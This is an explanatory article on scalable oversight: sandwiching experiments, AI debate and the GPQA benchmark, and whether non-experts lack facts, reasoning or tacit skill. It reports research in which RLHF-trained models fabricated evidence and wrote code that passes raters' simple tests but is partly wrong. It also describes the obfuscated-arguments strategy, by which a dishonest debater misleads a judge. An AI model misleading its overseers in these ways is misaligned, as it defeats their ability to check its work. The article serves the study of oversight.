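# Google-proof expert questions and what non-expert overseers with web search lack

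## Supervising AI on questions the supervisor cannot answer

A Google-proof question is a test question that skilled people outside its field mostly get wrong, even with ample time and unrestricted web access. Specialists write these questions, and other specialists confirm the answers. The best-known collection is GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers use the questions to measure what their AI models can do. AI safety researchers also use them to study supervision, because a capable person outside the field has no ready way to check the answers.

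Users of AI systems often already have to judge answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that large language models increasingly supply arguments their users could not have produced, and that users cannot tell from reading such an argument whether to accept its conclusion. A non-expert overseer is a capable person with no training in a field who must judge an AI's answer in it. How well such people can judge these answers matters for training AI systems as well as for using them.

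### Why human feedback needs competent raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training language models. People rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. No one looks up the correct answers, so the ratings stand in for them. This does little harm while the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

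Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on two small models. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. Raters had three minutes per reading question, with the passage on screen. Students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs, and they had ten minutes and could run the code. After RLHF on the reading task, with a reward model that imitated human judgements of similar answers, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose by 18.3 points.

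The raters' comments and the outputs show how this happened. The reading model had begun to quote selectively or make up evidence. The programming model wrote code that was partly wrong but passed the simple tests a rater was likely to try. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot study that raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

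These raters could read the passage but were short of time, and most of them could probably have settled the question with half an hour. Half an hour helps much less when a rater must judge an answer in quantum chemistry without ever having studied the subject.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a stronger AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of the term. In a 2016 definition, the problem is that human attention is scarce and has to be used efficiently. In a 2022 definition, the problem is that the AI may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. The second problem is harder because money can buy more hours of attention but not a supervisor with skills that no human has. Google-proof questions are meant to imitate this harder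 problem. Scalable oversight is still experimental, and the same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Sandwiching

If an AI system knows more than anybody, nobody can check the supervisor's work in an experiment. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, adopted a workaround that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Her method uses a model that outperforms some people but not others, and is called sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups.

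1. The researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than a specialist.
2. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever oversight technique is on trial. They may take no help from the specialists, and that includes anything the specialists have already written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model now does the task reliably.
4. Only then do the specialists come in. They examine the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision.
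5. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the cycle until they can say whether it works, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do.

Cotra used medical advice as an example. A language model's training data contains far more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with much bad advice from the internet. A group of people with no medical training try to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or medical books. Doctors then assess the results.

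The experiment depends on the ban on expert help because it imitates a future in which no human specialist knows the answer and there is nothing to look up. A technique that relies on expert material at any point before the final marking would not have that material then. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. The non-expert is a user who can neither fully specify nor verify a program, and the expert sees only the finished specification document.

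Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. They used answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other answered QuALITY questions within five minutes, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

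| Average accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, but well below the experts. They were also sometimes sure of wrong answers. On the exam questions, the participants' pooled vote was right 81% of the time when it reached the highest level of confidence. Conditions were easier than in real supervision, since participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which of their tactics worked.

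According to their notes, on the exam questions they came to trust the model for facts and definitions but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, so they asked it for facts and did much of the reasoning themselves. The rules barred them from searching the web when they worked alone, so some of the model's help may have been no more than a search engine would have provided.

A question is useful in an experiment of this kind only if it meets three conditions. Someone must know the answer, so that the experimenters can score the overseer. The overseer must be unable to find the answer without the AI, because otherwise the experiment does not test the oversight technique. The model must also sometimes be wrong, because otherwise an overseer who approved every answer would get a perfect score, and the experimenters could not distinguish careful checking from blind trust.

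It is hard to satisfy all three together. If somebody knows an answer, it has quite possibly been written down, and a web search may find it. Even without the web, a test of oversight on ordinary exam questions can fail because a participant is good at trivia. In the 2022 experiment, two of the ten people beat the model's best result unaided. One scored 84% on the exam questions, where the other four in the group averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on the timed stories, against 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the analysis and acknowledged that this introduced a selection effect.

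### Judges, consultants and debaters

Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom wall. The cause is either a leaking pipe or condensation, and the owner, who knows nothing about plumbing, has to decide which before paying for repairs. The owner has the same role as the judge in an oversight experiment, which is the person or weaker AI model that decides which answer is right.

In a consultancy, one plumber argues for one cause while the owner asks questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the arrangement, assigned the consultant's answer at random, so half the time the plumber argues for the wrong cause. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a knowledgeable, possibly dishonest party and a rater who cannot tell. In open consultancy, the plumber argues for whichever cause seems right to them, which is closer to what happens when a person asks a chatbot a question and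 then presses it for reasons.

In a debate, two plumbers argue for different causes in front of the owner, and each can attack the other's claims. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a rival who knows as much will catch a plumber who has the wrong answer, and the owner can rely on the claims that survive, even if they can't verify them alone.

Requiring a consultant to defend an assigned wrong answer can make consultancy look worse than it need be, and debate look better by comparison. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as their baseline. Open consultancy has its own risk, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) set out to measure in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A judge who goes along with whatever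 the consultant has chosen will reinforce the consultant's mistakes if the verdicts are used in training.

What the owner lacks matters as much as who does the arguing. In an information asymmetry, the AI sees material, usually a text, that the judge does not, as when the plumber has put a camera behind the wall and the owner has not seen the pictures. In a capability asymmetry, the AI and the judge see the same material but the AI is better at using it, as when both look at the pictures but only the plumber can tell a slow leak at a joint from condensation. Showing the owner the pictures removes the information asymmetry but not the capability asymmetry.

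### From hidden stories to the open web

Most early experiments on debate between language models gave the debaters information the judge lacked, nearly always in the same way. The judge reads a question about a science fiction story from QuALITY and two possible answers. The debaters have the whole story and may quote short passages from it, but the judge sees no other part of the text.

There were good practical reasons to start with stories hidden from the judge. The stories are fictional, so general knowledge hardly helps. In Michael and colleagues' data, judges began within five points of even odds in 91% of debates. Readers with unlimited time had already agreed on the correct answers. The wrong answers were also plausible enough to defend, which mattered because language models given the wrong side of an exam question often conceded. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating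 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, add that a judge without the story has to use what the debaters say, because it can't ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge as a judge with the same material could. Hiding the story also let them use the strongest available model as the judge. When they tried weaker judges on questions without a hidden text, they suspected that the judges' poor deliberation was undermining the test.

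A drawback of this set-up is that the debaters' expertise is artificial. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the set-up as raising the debaters above the judge by giving them better access to information. Michael and colleagues note that in an unlimited debate the debaters could reveal the entire story and the gap would disappear, which is one reason they penalised the judge slightly for each further round. A specialist, by contrast, cannot close the gap with a layperson by reading a document aloud. Michael and colleagues call theirs a "limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues list the same limitation for their own work.

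*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the judge in these experiments as artificially limited. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman AI to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they want the gap between judge and debaters to come from differences in capability too. Much of the judge's work when the story is hidden is getting the debaters to reveal the decisive passage, whereas when the judge can see everything, the challenge, as Elasky and colleagues put it, is to verify or falsify a visible answer.

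Ordinary exam questions hide no text from the overseer, but they keep the overseer from knowing the answer only if searching is banned. Real overseers face no such ban. If a judge fails because they lack a fact they could have found in two minutes of searching, the failure is weak evidence about supervising a system that knows more than its users can find out. Researchers therefore wanted questions that stay hard even with full web access, so that they could stop hiding text and banning searches. Khan and colleagues recommended returning to the sandwiching design once stronger models arrived, and named GPQA as a dataset to use for it.

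When experimenters hide a story from a judge, we know what the judge lacks. They withhold nothing from a non-expert facing a Google-proof question, who has the question, the answer options, a search engine and plenty of time. Yet the non-expert usually picks a wrong answer, while a specialist with the same materials usually picks the right one. What does the non-expert still lack when lookup is allowed?

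## Missing knowledge, missing reasoning and tacit skill, and what each implies for a test of oversight

Someone who gets a question wrong even with web search may have failed to find a fact they needed, or may have had all the facts but been unable to reason from them to the answer. They may also lack tacit skill, an ability that people gain through practice and cannot fully explain, such as sensing that a result is implausible. A wrong answer looks the same in each case, so the cause cannot be identified from a test score.

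A researcher can test whether a non-expert lacks knowledge, reasoning or tacit skill by giving help in stages. The researcher first provides every fact a question needs, and any errors this removes were due to missing knowledge. Next, the researcher adds the steps of inference from those facts to the answer, which removes the errors due to missing reasoning. If errors remain, the non-expert can practice on a few hundred similar problems, seeing the right answer after each, and then take a test on new ones. Improvement that no written instructions would have produced suggests tacit skill.

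Worked steps normally end in the answer, so a person can copy the last line without following the rest. To avoid this, the researcher can work through a similar problem instead. People also learn ordinary facts and methods while they practise, so the practice group needs to do better than a comparison group that has the same facts and methods in writing.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes expertise in similar terms. An expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, which includes knowing which beliefs, databases or instruments to use. A novice who hears an expert's argument usually lacks some or all of its premises, has trouble judging how well they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that might defeat it. A fact sheet would supply the premises, and worked steps would help the novice judge the support.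 Objections are harder to supply, because no argument comes with a complete list of its possible flaws.

### The pH of a very dilute acid

Finding the pH of 10⁻⁸ mol/L hydrochloric acid at 25 °C is an easy chemistry problem that illustrates how the gaps differ. It is not Google-proof, since anyone who searches for it by name will find the solution.

pH is a measure of acidity. It equals minus the base-ten logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions. Pure water has a pH of 7, acids have lower values and alkalis higher ones. Hydrochloric acid splits up completely in water, and each molecule releases one hydrogen ion, so the formula that most people would look up uses the concentration of the acid as the concentration of hydrogen ions. It gives a pH of 8. That cannot be right, because 8 is alkaline and adding acid to water does not make it alkaline.

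The formula leaves out the ions that water produces by itself. A few water molecules split into hydrogen ions and hydroxide ions, and at 25 °C the concentrations of the two always multiply to 10⁻¹⁴. Write h for the concentration of hydrogen ions. The concentration of hydroxide is then 10⁻¹⁴/h, and the concentration of chloride from the acid is 10⁻⁸. The solution as a whole carries no charge, so the positive ions must balance the negative ones:

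h = 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹⁴/h

Multiplying by h and rearranging gives

h² − 10⁻⁸h − 10⁻¹⁴ = 0

The positive solution is h ≈ 1.051 × 10⁻⁷, so the pH is about 6.98, very slightly acidic.

Suppose an AI answers 8 and someone has to check it. An engineer who is good at balance equations but never learned that water splits into ions would balance the hydrogen ions against the chloride, get 8 and approve the answer. The engineer is missing knowledge, which one sentence about water's ions would supply.

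A different overseer knows about water's ions but not how to use the information. They might add the acid's 10⁻⁸ to the 10⁻⁷ found in pure water and get a pH of 6.96. They would then reject the AI's answer and replace it with another wrong one. The added acid causes slightly less water to split, so the water contributes less than 10⁻⁷. More facts would not help, because this already follows from the rule that the hydrogen and hydroxide concentrations multiply to 10⁻¹⁴. The overseer is missing a reasoning step, the charge balance.

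A student might have the facts and be able to follow every step, yet accept 8 because nothing about it looks odd. A working chemist would question 8 before doing any algebra. The example shows how a sense of implausibility helps a checker, but the skill isn't fully tacit, because the chemist can explain the doubt and the student can learn the warning in a sentence. It would be fully tacit if the chemist had the same doubt but couldn't explain it.

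### Not knowing what to search for, and running out of time

The engineer could have read about water's ions within a minute. But a search for the pH of hydrochloric acid may well lead to the formula that gives 8, and nothing would prompt the engineer to search for something they had never heard of. A fact sheet would solve this problem, so by the definition above the problem is part of the knowledge gap. But somebody has to pick the facts for the sheet out of all of chemistry, and Goldman would count that as part of an expert's skill.

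A researcher can test whether non-experts are able to select the facts they need by giving one group a short sheet of those facts and another group a thick textbook that contains them among thousands of others. If the sheet helps and the textbook does not, the non-experts could not select what they needed. A third group could get only a list of search terms. If they do as well as the group with the sheet, the facts were available through search and the non-experts lacked only the terms to find them. An AI that supplied such terms would let overseers read the facts in independent sources instead of relying on its word, although it could also steer them away from the page that matters.

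Lack of time can look like a reasoning gap. Someone who could work out the charge balance in an hour will fail if they have five minutes. Giving the same person more time and no other help shows which one is the problem. The extra time has to be limited, because a non-expert with several years to spare can become an expert. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability keeps novices from becoming experts before they have to judge. A Google-proof question needs a similar assumption that "ample time" is enough to look things up and think them through, but not enough to learn the field.

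### What specialists know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a crowd but usually can't say how.

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. To correct a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the squared speed divided by that angle. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and nobody learns to balance by memorising it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers use practical classes because, according to Polanyi, neither words nor pictures can convey this knowledge.

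He also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it. So people can learn to react to a regularity that they cannot report.

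Polanyi goes further and argues that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because somebody has to understand and apply even the most explicit instructions. If so, a sheet of facts or worked steps always relies on some unwritten skill. The three-way distinction can still hold, but the researcher should ask whether any educated person has that skill or only a specialist does.

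The sociologists Collins and Evans draw roughly this line in *Rethinking Expertise*. Their "periodic table" of expertises includes five levels of knowledge of a specialty. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, a fact short enough to print on a beer mat. Above it are popular understanding, which comes from popular accounts of science, and primary source knowledge. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) defines the latter as what a non-expert can gain by diligently reading the scientific journals without taking part in the life of the specialty. These three levels need only the tacit knowledge that everyone in a society shares, such as how to use its language.

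The top two levels need the specialists' own tacit knowledge, which people pick up by spending time with them. Someone with interactional expertise can understand and discuss the field but can't do its work, while someone with contributory expertise can also do the work and add to the field. A non-expert with a web browser can get as far as primary source knowledge, and Collins argues in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that a "gulf" separates this from interactional expertise.

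One of Collins's examples shows how a diligent reader can go wrong. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, decided against distributing antiretroviral drugs that reduce the risk of mothers passing HIV to their children. He urged members of parliament to read the large literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, one of these drugs. That literature existed, but Collins reports that by then mainstream scientists had virtually no disagreement about short courses of treatment for pregnant women, and that the only real controversy had concerned long-term use. A reader who had only the papers could not tell how seriously specialists took them.

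For his other example, Collins sent a dozen gravitational-wave physicists a published paper arguing that their detectors could not work. The paper's author had a post at an established university, and a physicist in the field called the paper "professionally done." Ten people replied, and none intended to study it further. Only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds. The others mentioned things such as the author's many self-citations, the tone of the abstract, and the fact that physicists had long since stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously. Eight had never heard of the journal, and nine had never heard of the author.

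Collins had studied this community since 1972 but could use hardly any of these cues. He had not heard of the journal either, but he could not conclude anything from that because he did not know which journals a physicist should know. An experienced physicist from another field searched for the author online and found no obvious warning signs.

This was one paper and ten respondents, and Collins does not claim that the paper was wrong. The physicists were deciding whether it deserved their time, not checking it. Collins also thinks specialists could explain some of their criteria to outsiders, so some of what looks tacit may just not have been written down yet. A review in American Scientist objects that the scheme works less well when several specialties compete than when one is plainly relevant. Google-proof questions mostly fit the scheme, since each belongs to one field and has an agreed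 answer. They may also depend less than research does on judgement that specialists can't put into words, because specialists must be able to confirm the answers. Tacit skill could still help a specialist choose an approach or notice an absurd option.

### Why the gaps do not simply add up

The size of a gap depends on what other help the person already has. The following invented results illustrate this for non-experts on a four-option test, where blind guessing would score 25%.

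| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Facts only | 45% |
| Method only | 40% |
| Facts and method | 70% |

Giving people the facts first adds 11 points, and then giving them the method adds another 25. In the reverse order, the method adds 6 points and the facts add another 30. So a researcher who starts with the facts will conclude that reasoning is the bigger problem, while one who starts with the method will conclude that facts are, even though both tested the same people on the same questions.

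Averaging the two orders gives 20.5 points for facts and 15.5 for method, which add up to the full 36-point improvement. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats facts and method evenly, but it hides that 19 of the 36 points appear only when a person has both. The pH problem also requires both. An overseer who knows to use the charge balance still needs the figure for water's ions to get the right answer. The second overseer had that figure but didn't use the charge balance, and got the wrong answer, 6.96.

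The definitions at the start of this section count facts first, so the knowledge gap is 11 points and the reasoning gap is 25. This order makes sense for overseers with web access because facts are the help they can most easily get for themselves. But a small gain in a study that supplies only facts does not show that facts matter little.

The people with both kinds of help still got 30% of the questions wrong. Missing tacit skill may not explain all of these errors, because some people may have misread the sheet or made arithmetic mistakes, and some questions may have been faulty. Only the practice test can show how much of the rest is due to missing tacit skill.

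### Answering and verifying

Judging an answer can be much easier than producing it. Someone who cannot solve the pH equation can still use a calculator to confirm that h = 1.051 × 10⁻⁷ satisfies it. But this does not show that the equation is the right one. If the AI had left out water's ions, its equation would have been h = 10⁻⁸, and its answer would have passed the same check.

Zhang and colleagues say that to count as evidence, a check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks exactly one, a single check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, and the organiser would have to check 95 requirements for a 95% chance of finding it.

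More checking also makes an overseer more likely to reject a true claim, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. If an overseer judges each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, they would pass every step of a sound twenty-step argument only about 36% of the time.

Verifying an answer is sometimes no easier than producing one. Outsiders could read the physicists' complete paper and still could not tell what to make of it. But this isn't always so, and non-experts who fail to answer test questions might still be able to verify an AI's answers. The two tasks are more alike than usual on a multiple-choice test, because the right answer is already on the page, but the test-taker has no argument to examine. To measure the gaps that matter for oversight, a researcher would have to repeat the tests with facts, reasoning steps and practice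 while non-experts judged an AI's proposed answers.

### Quotations for an overseer who lacks facts

If the overseer lacks only facts, checkable quotations may be enough. For example, an AI could quote a handbook on water's ions, and an engineer could check the passage in the handbook and then solve the rest of the problem unaided. A debate can make this safer, because when one debater quotes the simple formula for pH, the other can quote the warning that it fails for very dilute acids.

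A protocol that works this way is useful, but its success is little evidence that it would help a judge evaluate reasoning better than their own, because the judge could already reason well enough and needed only the material. Elasky and colleagues raise this possibility about the experiments with hidden stories, where debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than better verification.

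Quotations have limits even for supplying facts, because the overseer can confirm that a source contains certain words but must still decide whether they apply to the case. The simple pH formula, for example, can be quoted accurately in a case where it doesn't apply. Mbeki's parliament could have confirmed every quotation about AZT and still misjudged the state of the science.

### Breaking an argument into steps

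If the overseer cannot follow the reasoning, the protocol has to break the argument into steps small enough for them to check. Debate is supposed to make this practical, because the judge needs to check only the step on which the debaters disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to a single library call inside it, and finally claims that the installed version of the library differs from the one in the documentation, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

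This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument is long and only a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge sees little difference between the two cases.

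They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two large primes that are extremely hard to recover. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors other than itself, and picks some number X. Tightened slightly, the argument makes two claims:

1. The number has no prime factor up to X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the two claims together would prove that RSA-2048 is prime. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false. But anyone who could tell which one, for every choice of X, could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater would therefore have to solve a very hard problem to refute an argument that is easy to invent.

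Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause problems in a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of its type. They worry more about a general strategy. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

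As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Honest arguments on the same questions were too long to stand out, since less than half of one took about 30 statements. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single statement to reach the right verdict.

Specialists think with concepts that laypeople lack, so an argument that is short for a specialist can become very long when someone explains it in full to an outsider. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI: a computation can be short in a form that an AI could judge, but too long for the AI to write down in a form that a human could judge.

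Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proposed a partial theoretical solution in which the second debater, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, must then show that one of the probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. However, some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims.

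Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use an example to show how much an argument's stability matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and a debater called Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least one sixth of them. If her opponent, Bob, checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misreported. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under their protocol, Bob can point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

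The savings grow when the debaters also break down each sub-claim. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, a full check three levels down would cover 970,299 statements. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a flawed branch at each level, one run of the debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers and not how they arrive at them.

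They argue that people should distrust an argument anyway if it relies on many uncertain judgements all being right. That is reasonable for a literature survey, but a derivation in physics or chemistry is often a chain in which one wrong step ruins the result. Checking random steps then saves no work unless a second route leads to the same answer. Many Google-proof questions may have solutions of this type, though most are probably short enough for a judge to check every step.

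The theory also assumes that the judge decides the small questions at the bottom of the argument correctly, since it defines human judgement as the standard of truth there. But a non-expert may get these wrong too. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A debate experiment on questions with a reasoning gap therefore tests both whether the debaters can narrow the dispute to the right step and whether the judge can judge that step correctly.

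### Grounds that no one can state

Breaking an argument into steps does not help if an expert's main reason for a belief is experience rather than an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising over many examples, and they see debate as a way to verify the first kind. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step. An honest debater who relies on experience can say only that results like this one usually turn out to be wrong. The opponent can deny this, and the judge has nothing to check.

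The judge can still look for indirect evidence. Goldman distinguishes accepting a conclusion because you can assess the argument from accepting it because the speaker seems to know more. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the listener has some reason to believe the first even without understanding the dispute. He warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. This warning matters more for AI systems trained on human approval, because Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted a model's wrong answers much more often after it had been trained this way.

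Agreement between several advisers can mislead in a similar way. Goldman shows that a second expert's opinion adds no evidence if that expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong. An overseer who asks two copies of the same model may be in this position.

He thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true has shown that they know something, even to people who don't understand their methods. An overseer could likewise test an AI on questions whose answers later become visible, and then trust it on others. This assumes that the AI is equally reliable when nobody will be able to check, which is one of the things oversight is supposed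 to establish.

If the judges lack tacit skill, the results of a debate experiment are hard to interpret. The debate may fail because the reason that settles the question can't be put into words, and better debate rules would not have fixed that. If it succeeds, the judges may only have picked the debater who sounded more expert, which would stop working once a dishonest model learned to sound equally expert.

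### Whether a mixed test is good enough

Real overseers usually have all of these gaps at once. Someone who has never studied quantum chemistry lacks the facts, the methods and the tacit skill, and an AI system would exploit whichever was weakest. One could therefore object that a benchmark which mixes the gaps is realistic, and that separating them would make the test artificial again, as it was with the hidden stories. If debate makes non-experts more accurate on Google-proof questions, it is useful whatever the reason for the improvement.

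This is a good argument for using mixed questions to decide whether a protocol is worth having for similar questions and people, but a weaker one for relying on the result elsewhere. Suppose that debate raises accuracy from 34% to 45% in the invented example, and that a sheet of facts would have done the same. If the debaters were in effect just supplying those facts, the gain would disappear for overseers who already had them, and debate would not protect against an AI whose advantage lay in reasoning. If debate had made hard reasoning checkable, the gain should carry over to both cases. The score is the same either way, and we can't tell from it whether the quotations, the division into steps or the opponent made the difference.

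Researchers can keep the mixed questions and add two comparison groups of non-experts, one with the fact sheet and no AI, and the other with the fact sheet and the debate. If the debate doesn't help people who already have the facts, it was probably serving as a way to look things up. If it does help them, it provides something the sheet cannot. Sandwiching experiments don't allow help from specialists, which the sheet would provide, so these groups would have to run alongside the main experiment, in which the overseers have only the AI and the web.

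## What the human validation of GPQA measured

The human validation of GPQA compared how often specialists in a question's field and people with advanced training in other fields answered it correctly. The comparison was meant to show that specialists could answer the questions and capable outsiders could not. David Rein, who created GPQA, says in an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* that scalable oversight was a major reason for building it.

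### Writing and checking the questions

One of GPQA's creators describes the procedure in a post on the New York University (NYU) website. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Another specialist in the same field answered it and commented on it, and one round of revision followed. Then a third specialist tried the question, as did three non-experts with open access to the web.

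A single round of revision leaves some errors in place. Critics on social media later pointed out a physics question with faulty wording. The second specialist had already explained the fault, but too late for the question to be changed.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the non-experts as doctoral candidates in other fields. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that experts tried each other's questions, which showed how hard the chemistry questions were for physicists. Using experts from other fields was a good choice because the two groups probably had similar general ability and experience of difficult exams, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects training in the question's own field. A group from the general public would also have differed from the specialists in their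 knowledge of mathematics and basic science.

The non-experts also had reasons to try hard, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain GPQA's results. The budget, at an average of almost $100 an hour, allowed roughly 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each specialist's attempt and 20 minutes for each non-expert's. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because right answers earned large bonuses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who make human comparisons to report at least how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they motivated the participants, since people who make little effort produce an artificially low score.

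### What the two groups scored

The specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time, according to figures quoted in From the New World. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

The specialists' accuracy is also reported as 74%. The NYU post explains that GPQA's creators read all the specialists' comments and found that, in a quarter of the cases where a specialist had disagreed with the question's writer, the specialist explained how they had gone wrong. For example, the first specialist to try the disputed physics question admitted to a careless mistake. Disagreements made up 35% of the specialists' answers, so a quarter of them is about 9% of the total, and counting those as correct raises 65% to 74%. The non-experts' 34% was not adjusted this way, so the fairer comparison is between 65% and 34%, a gap of 31 points.

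The non-experts scored nine percentage points above chance. They made three attempts at each of GPQA's 448 questions, or 1,344 in total. If those attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way. The real margin is somewhat wider because the same people answered several questions, but the lead is still too large to be luck.

To estimate how many answers people knew, we can correct the scores for guessing. Suppose that someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Their score a is then

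a = k + 0.25(1 − k)

which rearranges to

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

| | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 65% | 53% |
| Specialists, with recognised mistakes counted as right | 74% | 65% |
| Non-experts with the web | 34% | 12% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 0% |

By this estimate, non-experts with web access knew the answers to about one in eight questions, and specialists knew between half and two thirds.

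The correction assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, but test-takers often have partial knowledge. Someone who knew no answers but could always rule out one wrong option would score 33%, almost the same as the non-experts. False beliefs have the opposite effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that the question writers designed GPQA's wrong options to draw in non-experts. If non-experts knew 20% of the answers but were misled so often that they got only 17.5% of the other questions right, they would also score 34%. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than the rough estimate of 12%.

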